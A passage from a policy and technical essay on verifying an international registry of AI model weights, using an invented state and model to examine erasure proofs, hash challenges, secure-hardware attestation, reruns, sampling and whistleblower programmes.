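2. The inspector sends it random data exactly as large as its writable memory.
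3. When all the data has arrived, the inspector asks for it back.
4. If the returned data matches, the device must have stored all of it, so there was no room for anything else.

The data must be random because a device could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved. Suppose a server has 15 terabytes of storage and State A tries to keep A-018, which takes up 1 terabyte, on it. The server then has only 14 terabytes left for 15 terabytes of random data, so it cannot return all of the data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) similarly defines success as a moment when the device's memory is identical to the inspector's data, which must be as large as all the writable memory.

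The device can return a summary instead of the whole fill. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes a 2010 protocol in which the device computes a keyed hash of the random data, and the key is the last part of the data to arrive. The device can't start hashing until it has the key, so it has to store everything that came before.

Sending enough data is still a burden. samdorey estimates that a rack of AI servers with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would need two to three hours over a link of 400 gigabits per second. The alternative is to send a short random seed and have the device calculate the fill from it. The device writes a label into each location n:

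L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are locations whose labels the device has already calculated. The inspector then asks for the labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A cheating device that threw some labels away would be too slow to recalculate them on request. Recalculating any label that the inspector might request takes at least 65,536 hashes, and the processor in samdorey's experiments could compute about 40,900 in a millisecond.

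Random requests are enough to catch a large file. If A-018 takes up one fifteenth of the server's storage, each request has a 1 in 15 chance of hitting a missing label. The chance of passing 100 requests is (14/15)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of passing 200 is about 1 in a million.

samdorey estimates that this method would take about 43 minutes for the working memory of one compute tray with Nvidia's GB200 chips, and about 24 hours if the tray also has 15 terabytes of disks. These figures are scaled up from tests on smaller hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on real microcontrollers with at most 440 kilobytes of memory. Heron-2 is more than four million times that size.

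### What the proof assumes

The inspector has to know how much memory the device has. If State A hides a second drive inside the case, the device can fill the declared drive as required and still keep the model on the hidden one.

The device must also get no outside help, or it could pass the inspector's data to another machine and fetch it back on request. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that every such protocol up to 2019 relied on this isolation. Newer protocols measure how quickly the device responds, which limits how far away a helper could be. Inspectors must wipe all linked devices at once for the same reason. If they wiped the disks one at a time, State A could move the model from disk to disk ahead of them.

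Some protocols guarantee the erasure of only part of the memory. The weakest in the survey by Gil-Pons and colleagues guarantees that one thirty-second is erased, which on a 15-terabyte server would leave room for seven copies of Heron-2. Proofs of space, a related technique for showing that a computer has set aside storage, have a similar weakness. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) points out that they need much more memory than they prove is full, so a large share might not be erased.

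Even a good wipe has to leave the software that carries it out. samdorey expects the unwiped space to be less than 1 gibibyte per server, about a thousandth of what A-018 needs. But across a fleet of 6,250 servers, this space could total up to 6.7 terabytes, enough for State A to spread six copies of A-018 across them. Inspectors would therefore have to compare what is left on each server with the software that should be there.

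These protocols were designed to remove malicious software from cheap devices, not to prevent forensic recovery. Traces of the old data may remain in a drive's spare cells, so State A should still shred drives it no longer needs.

If all the assumptions hold, the inspector knows that the wiped machines do not contain Heron-2. The inspector learns nothing about a drive in a ministry, because filling the servers at Site 2 with random numbers cannot overwrite a file on an unconnected drive.

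### Why destroying every declared copy proves so little

The argument against any global proof of deletion has three premises:

1. Exact copies of a model are interchangeable, so any one of them gives its holder the whole model.
2. A copy may exist outside the declared set.
3. Destroying one copy leaves the others intact.

It follows that State A could destroy every declared copy in front of inspectors and still have Heron-2.

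The first premise is true of any digital file. Near-copies are also a problem, because State A loses very little if it deletes Heron-2 but keeps A-018. A deletion order would have to cover the model's derivatives, which inspectors could list from the lineage records.

The third premise has an exception. Destroying the only key makes every file encrypted with it unreadable, including files the inspectors don't know about. If a thief had taken an encrypted backup of Heron-2 without the key, cryptographic erasure would make the stolen file unusable. It would not affect a copy somebody made after decrypting the weights.

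Better monitoring could help with the second premise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later require the operator to produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. If such taps had been in place since before Heron-2's training began, State A could hardly have sent out 2 terabytes without leaving a record that it would have to explain. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying out drives. For a model that already exists when the taps are installed, the premise would still have to be assumed, because the taps cannot reveal copies made earlier.

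Inspectors cannot rule out hidden missiles either, but destroying a declared missile still shrinks the arsenal. Suppose that State A has 100 declared missiles and h hidden ones. When inspectors watch workers cut one up, the total falls from 100 + h to 99 + h. Whatever h is, State A has one missile fewer and would need a factory to replace it. Now suppose that State A has four declared copies of Heron-2 and h hidden ones. If it destroys all four declared copies, the total falls from 4 + h to h. State A has lost the model only if h is zero, because it can rebuild its whole stock from a single hidden copy in an afternoon.

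### What a supervised retirement can still achieve

State A can make a dated statement, for example that from noon on 30 June it holds no data from which it could recover Heron-2 or any registered derivative. If inspectors find a copy in September, State A can't describe it as a backup it had not yet reported. Any use of the model after that date would also be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The statement is of little use if nobody can recognise the model later. Before deleting the model, State A should therefore deposit a fingerprint of it and its answers to a fixed set of prompts, because neither could be produced once the model was gone.

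Inspectors can also witness the destruction. They should first hash each of the four copies, or State A could shred a drive full of random numbers and keep the real copy. The developer would then destroy the keys, wipe the machines that stay in service and shred the other drives. This would leave thieves with fewer places to steal the model from. The search beforehand would probably find any copy that a researcher had forgotten, so a state that wanted to keep Heron-2 would have to hide one deliberately. Inspectors could still watch for the thousands of chips that large-scale use of a hidden copy would require.

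### Whether a sealed archive is better

State A could put the last copy in an archive that it cannot open alone, instead of deleting it. The model's developer would encrypt the weights with one key, and an international body would encrypt the result with another. The body would never see the unencrypted weights, and neither side could recover them without the other's key. On later visits, inspectors would hash the encrypted file to confirm that it was still the one they had sealed.

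A seal on the vault would not be enough protection. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as one helpful layer, but doubts that anyone can soon guarantee they would withstand a highly capable state. He also assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards. The double encryption makes the vault less critical, because a state that broke in would still lack the second key.

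Like deletion, archiving does not prove that State A has no other copy elsewhere. However, it weakens one motive for hiding a copy. A government that might need Heron-2 again, to investigate an accident or because the agreement had collapsed, would give up less by handing over its other copies if one stayed in the archive. It would have to trust the body not to lose its key or refuse to use it. Inspectors who found a suspicious file could also compare it with the archived weights, and a company that had promised to preserve its models could keep its promise.

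The main drawback is the continuing risk of theft. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a single archived copy has about a 2 per cent chance of being stolen over 20 years, although the thief would also need both keys. For most retired models, keeping a sealed copy is probably still better than deletion, because inspectors can check a sealed file every year but have nothing to re-check after a claimed deletion. Deletion makes more sense for a model that no party expects to need again and whose theft would be catastrophic.

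## Checking that a declaration is correct and complete

Inspectors mainly need equipment that both sides trust in order to check that a declaration is correct, but to check that it is also complete, they need evidence about places that State A never mentioned.

### A fresh challenge for a stored file

If inspectors simply asked for the hash of the file at Site 3, State A could read 7c1e…b94d from its own registry entry and give the right answer without having the file. They need to ask something that State A can answer only by reading the weights at that moment. Computer scientists have designed such checks since at least 2007, mainly for customers who want to know that a cloud company still has their data. A version for Heron-2 could have four steps:

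1. When State A declares the model, a computer that both sides trust picks 50 long random numbers. For each number r, it computes H(r ‖ file), the hash of r followed by the whole file.
2. The inspectors keep the numbers and the answers, about 3 kilobytes in all. They never receive the weights.
3. On a later visit, they give State A one unused number.
4. State A hashes that number together with the file in the vault, and the inspectors compare the result with their stored answer.

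Each random number r can be used only once, because State A could save the answer and reuse it. r also has to come before the file in the hash input. If it came last, State A could save SHA-256's short running value for the file, delete the weights and still answer every challenge.

Inspectors could instead use the model's Merkle tree and ask for random blocks, which would require no prepared answers. But State A would have to hand over those pieces of the weights, about 420 megabytes for 100 blocks, and it might refuse.

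A correct answer proves that State A can read the file, but the file may not be in the vault. A machine there could pass the challenge to Site 1 and return Site 1's answer. The simplest remedy is to unplug the network cables during the test. Where that would interrupt a service, inspectors could time the replies to small requests. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back, while a good solid-state drive finds a block in about a tenth of a millisecond. But timing would not expose a copy in the building next door. At Site 1, inspectors would also have to test both declared copies at once, on disconnected machines, or State A could use a single file to pass both tests.

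### Hashes signed by secure hardware

At Site 2 the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips, and inspectors cannot unplug them all. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could report the hash instead. A TEE is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates, so that even the operating system cannot read or alter what runs inside it. In a process called remote attestation, the processor uses a secret key to sign a statement of the software it has loaded, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signed report also contains a number supplied by whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

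*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to weights. The system computes a SHA-256 hash of them once, at startup, and the hardware signs it. The hash covers both the base model and an add-on from further training, so swapping the add-on would change the hash. Another signed statement ties each output to the model, the input and the model's standing instructions. Inspectors at Site 2 could use the signed hash to match a replica to its registry entry, and the second statement to confirm that the replica had produced a particular answer.

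In the June 2025 version of their report, Scher and Thiergart rated this way of matching models as "medium" in feasibility and one to four years away. "Medium" meant that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the needed advances in a year. Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in the estimate, which assumed political will similar to that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

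They also noted that Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 chip at a time, which would have ruled out Heron-2. Newer chips do not have this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how they encrypt the links between several processors and let a remote party check the whole arrangement. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

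Security is the harder problem, because designers of TEEs mostly had remote attackers in mind, and State A would have the machines in its own building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025. In both, the attacker extracts secrets with a small device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. If those secrets included the signing key, State A could sign Heron-2's hash while running a different model. Both attacks exploit a weakness in how the processor encrypts its memory, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

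Inspectors could use cameras and surprise visits to make such tampering risky. They would still have to trust the manufacturer, which for a Chinese inspector would often mean an American company. Baker and colleagues add that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this technology and the related security hardware, across its own and AMD's versions. For now, a signed hash from State A's own chips is useful supporting evidence, but a rival government should not accept it without other evidence.

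### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could avoid relying on State A's chips by repeating some of its work on machines that both sides trust. State A would keep a log of prompts and answers from Site 2. The inspectors would choose a random sample from the log. They would then load a copy of Heron-2 whose hash matches the declared one in a secure facility and check whether it gives the same answers.

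Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a facility. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the computers, so they can trust the results. State A controls the room around the computers. It blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out only a small amount of information, such as "match" or "no match".

It may not be possible to build a system for verifying declarations. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how a highly secure building could also be open to continuous monitoring by both sides. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system with wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

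Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because a model writes one word fragment at a time but can read a finished text all at once. According to *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking a model's answers, a model often processes text three to five times faster when reading than when writing. To check a logged answer, inspectors feed it to the model along with the prompt and see which word fragment the model would have produced at each position.

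Even an honest rerun may not match exactly. Baker and colleagues list six causes, including deliberate randomness, rounding, and mixture-of-experts models that send a prompt to different experts depending on what else the system is processing. They think engineers could remove all six. For example, a model that calculates with whole numbers avoids most rounding differences because the order of additions no longer matters. But removing the causes would require State A to change how it runs its service.

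*DiFR* instead accepts small differences and measures them. One of its two methods reruns the model with the same random numbers and compares the word fragments it selects with those in the log. For example, Heron-2 might give "red" a probability of 0.50, "blue" 0.30 and "green" 0.20. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks "red" below 0.50, "blue" from 0.50 to 0.80 and "green" above that. A draw of 0.62 gives "blue". Rounding on the inspectors' machines might shift the first boundary to 0.501, but 0.62 would still give "blue". A different model might put that boundary at 0.65, so the same number would give "red". Over thousands of word fragments, the declared model's selections should differ from the log very rarely, and another model's much more often. The other method compares compressed versions of the values that the model computes internally.

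*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar checks against theft. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing slightly different words. The paper estimates how much variation normal computation produces, so that a checker can flag answers outside that range. It tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than Heron-2. A registry could use these checks to help guard the outgoing connections of sites that serve the public.

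Reruns can also test a lineage record. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), records hashes and checkpoints during fine-tuning. A client later picks some layers and training steps to check. The system compares hashes to confirm nobody has altered the stored data, then repeats that part of the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hash comparison has to come first because rerunning training from altered records would prove nothing about the original training.

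A rerun checks only the work in the log. If State A answered a million prompts with Heron-2 but logged only 900,000, every logged answer would pass, and the rerun would not reveal the missing 100,000.

### What a random sample can show

The invented fleet that runs A-018 has 6,250 servers, each with a disk cache. Inspectors don't need to open them all. Suppose that 1 per cent hold something other than what State A declared, and the inspectors check 300 at random. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding a correct server, so the chance of finding at least one wrong server is about

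1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951

or 95 per cent. The chance depends heavily on how many servers are wrong.

| Wrong servers out of 6,250 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 6 (about 0.1%) | 26% |
| 63 (about 1%) | 95% |
| 625 (10%) | Practically 100% |

The number of servers inspectors must check to detect a given error rate hardly depends on the size of the fleet. If 1 per cent of 62,500 servers were wrong, checking 300 would also give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But to be 95 per cent sure of finding a single wrong server among 6,250, inspectors would have to check 5,938. Repeated visits improve the chances: if six of the 6,250 servers are wrong and inspectors check a new random sample of 300 every month, they have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one within a year, provided that State A does not correct the servers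 in the meantime.

These figures also assume that State A cannot predict the sample. The inspectors should announce their 300 choices only after State A has handed over its full list, and then check them before anyone can replace the files.

If State A has 50 more servers in a building it never listed, inspectors will not find them by checking the listed servers, whether they check 300 or all 6,250.

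### How inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme

Nuclear inspectors learned about this limit in Iraq, whose declarations were largely correct about the material they covered but far from complete. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

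In response, the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state has to agree to it separately. It widens what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. Several of its provisions could be adapted for weights.

| The Additional Protocol adds | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Declarations of nuclear research, even without nuclear material | Plans for training and fine-tuning, before any covered weights exist |
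| Declarations of factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts | Purchases of AI chips and large storage systems |
| A description of every building on a nuclear site | Every room and network connection at a storage site |
| Access at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours during a visit already under way | Short-notice access to other machines at a declared site |
| Environmental samples, such as swabs from walls and equipment | None |

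The lack of an equivalent in the last row is a serious problem. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that a laboratory can detect years later, but copying a file leaves no such physical trace, and the file's owner can delete the logs. Two hours is also long enough to send Heron-2 four times over a 10-gigabit connection.

Krawec explains that the IAEA compares three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find and what other sources reveal. The third kind includes a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec considers a public version for AI one of the easiest tools to build, because it would need nobody's consent. Such a database might turn up a conference paper in which ministry staff described results from a model missing from the registry, but it could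 not locate a drive holding the weights.

### Six layers of evidence

Under Baker and colleagues' framework, inspectors have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will use whichever kind the inspectors check less well, so excellent monitoring of known data centres adds little if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

To check how known chips were used, inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. The 9,600 chips at Site 2 provide 6,912,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose that State A's records account for 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent, or 345,600 chip-hours, could be idle time or measurement error, but it would also be enough to run 30 undeclared replicas of Heron-2 on 480 chips all month.

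Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Each would address both declared and undeclared use, so the system could still work if one layer failed. Most of them reveal little about weights stored on a disk.

| Layer | How it works | Weights on a disk | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Only if no other chips can decrypt the file | Yes, in the greatest detail |
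| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips or servers | Only when somebody sends the file through a tapped cable | Yes |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power, heat or other physical signals | No | Yes, on a large scale |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to report it | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Yes, if someone who knows gives it away | Yes |
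| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, with luck | Yes |

The technical layers are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a basic limit of metering. The operator controls the number formats, the clock speeds and the work itself, so the same electricity can power different amounts of calculation. A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors would have to combine metering with reruns of the declared work, or State A could claim a million answers that it never computed and use the electricity for something else.

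The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues describe would give more detailed evidence about known data centres, but the method does not cover finding hidden computers.

Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on spotting the buildings. Developers can now spread a large training run across several smaller sites instead of using one enormous one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide AI clusters under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying this might need one of the few companies with experience of building underwater, whose staff could report it.

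### The case against relying on any registry

The strongest argument against a weights registry starts with the drive in the ministry and ends with the claim that the registry is worthless.

| Step in the argument | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| A copy is small. Two terabytes fit on one drive. | Yes |
| A stored copy is silent. It uses no chips and gives off no radiation. | Yes, until somebody copies or runs it |
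| A copy is perfect. It works as well as the declared original. | Yes, if its holder can decrypt it |
| So nobody can show that a registry is complete. | Yes, unless inspectors have monitored every exit since before training began |
| So states should not rely on the registry. | Only if they rely on it to prove that no other copy exists |

The last step is the weakest. States have relied on agreements that they could not verify completely. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Senate hearings on the 1987 missile treaty that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He thought the treaty's inspections were good enough for its purpose. But one hidden copy of a model matters far more than a few hidden missiles, so supporters of a registry need a different argument, and they offer three.

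One is that large-scale use needs thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide than a drive.

An undeclared copy is a violation in itself, as long as inspectors can show what it is. But they might find an encrypted drive in the ministry and be told that it contains films. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful responses to such ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate the particular office, then demand more intrusive checks, such as decrypting the drive in the shared facility. In an extreme case, if State A refused to decrypt the drive, they could require some of its data centres to shut down during the investigation.

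The third defence is that insiders can report a hidden copy. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between such employees and inspectors, in a building that the inspectors secure. Every meeting would last the same time so that nobody could identify an informant by how long theirs took. Employees could read the parts of the declaration related to their work and point out omissions. An engineer who had copied Heron-2 for the ministry would see that the entry listed only four copies. Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage people to speak.

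The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance of at least one report that year is 99.8 per cent if 300 people know, but only about 10 per cent if five do. A government would also choose those five for their loyalty, so the real figure could be lower.

### Small clusters and cheaper inference

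The arguments about chips and about insiders both fail when State A runs its hidden copy on a small scale. One replica of Heron-2 needs 16 chips. They would cost $480,000 at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues cite for Nvidia's H100. They would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home, based on Scher and Thiergart's ratio of about 1,000 H100s per megawatt. A few technicians could look after them.

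Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence would reliably reveal small-scale use, because so few people need to know about it. They also expect small uses to fall within the error margins of power meters. Only chip features and network taps might work, and only if the weights had stayed contained, for instance because no unmonitored chip could decrypt them. Neither could detect a copy already on the ministry's drive.

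How much this matters depends on what one replica can do. A replica that handles 100 tasks at once could not run a national economy or serve an army, but it might be able to search for weaknesses in another country's power grid. States that mainly fear large-scale economic or military use could gain a lot from the registry, while those that fear a single well-planned cyberattack would gain much less.

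If better chips and software each year halve the number of chips needed for the same amount of inference, work that takes 9,600 chips today would take 300 in five years. It could then run in one room, and inspectors would need far more precise methods to notice it.

State A could also spread its replicas out. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but each replica can work alone, so 600 replicas could run in 600 different offices. State A would still need 9,600 chips. Tracking new chips from the factory could make them hard to buy secretly, but State A might have bought them before tracking began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and 9,600 is about a quarter of 1 per cent of that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce such agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open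 whether consumer hardware, such as ordinary graphics cards, could also be used for violations.

Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to work forever at any fixed level of computing power. They see its role as monitoring the newest models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences. A registry entry would likewise be useful for a limited time. In its first years, it would be hard to use Heron-2 secretly on a large scale. Later this would be easy, but by then other states should have fixed the weaknesses that Heron-2 could exploit, and they might have better models of their own.

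The argument that an undeclared copy is a violation does not depend on how many chips the copy uses. But someone has to find the copy first, and finding a single copy would probably take a defector or a successful spy.

### What the checks cost

Every check gives inspectors some access to things that State A wants to protect. A challenge answered with one hash reveals almost nothing about the weights. Reruns are more sensitive, because the weights must enter a building that foreigners help run. Baker and colleagues recommend that tests there produce as little output as possible, ideally only a yes or no. A few kilobytes could be enough to leak a valuable algorithm.

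Reruns also require State A to keep the prompts that users sent. Storing them costs only around 0.01 per cent as much as processing the same text with a large model. The difficulty is privacy, because the prompts may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some companies promise customers that they will keep no data. State A could delete the logs after a few days if no discrepancy appeared, or large customers could keep their own logs and produce them when asked. Inspectors could also receive only hashes of the records and choose a random sample from them. State A could then delete the records that were not chosen.

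Countries may distrust the monitoring devices themselves, because a rival could build a tap or sensor that also spied on the data centre or sabotaged it. Both countries could use the same simple, published design and take random devices apart to check them. They might need millions of devices worldwide, since Baker and colleagues suggest one for every AI chip in a data centre to achieve the smallest error margins.

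Physical inspections are the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as ready for use now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Hashing one copy of A-018 takes about 33 minutes on a single processor core, so checking 300 servers would take a week around the clock if done one after another, or about 17 hours if done ten at a time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors or their equipment on site permanently. If inspectors could not tell well enough what some chips were doing, those chips would have to be switched off.

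Searching for stored copies would be far more intrusive than any of this. AI chips are specialised and take up space, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings. Data, however, is among the resources that Baker and colleagues list as having a small physical footprint, which makes it harder to account for without examining unrelated activities. To search everywhere Heron-2 could be stored, inspectors would need the right to enter every ministry, laboratory and private home and read every drive they found. No government would accept that, and a state that did would expose far more than its AI models.

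A limited right to name suspect buildings, like the location challenges in the cryptographic escrow, is a more realistic compromise. Proofs of erasure could then help clear individual machines of hidden files. Both work best when a government already has reason to suspect a particular place, so spending money on protecting informants may do more to expose a hidden copy than spending the same amount on sensors.
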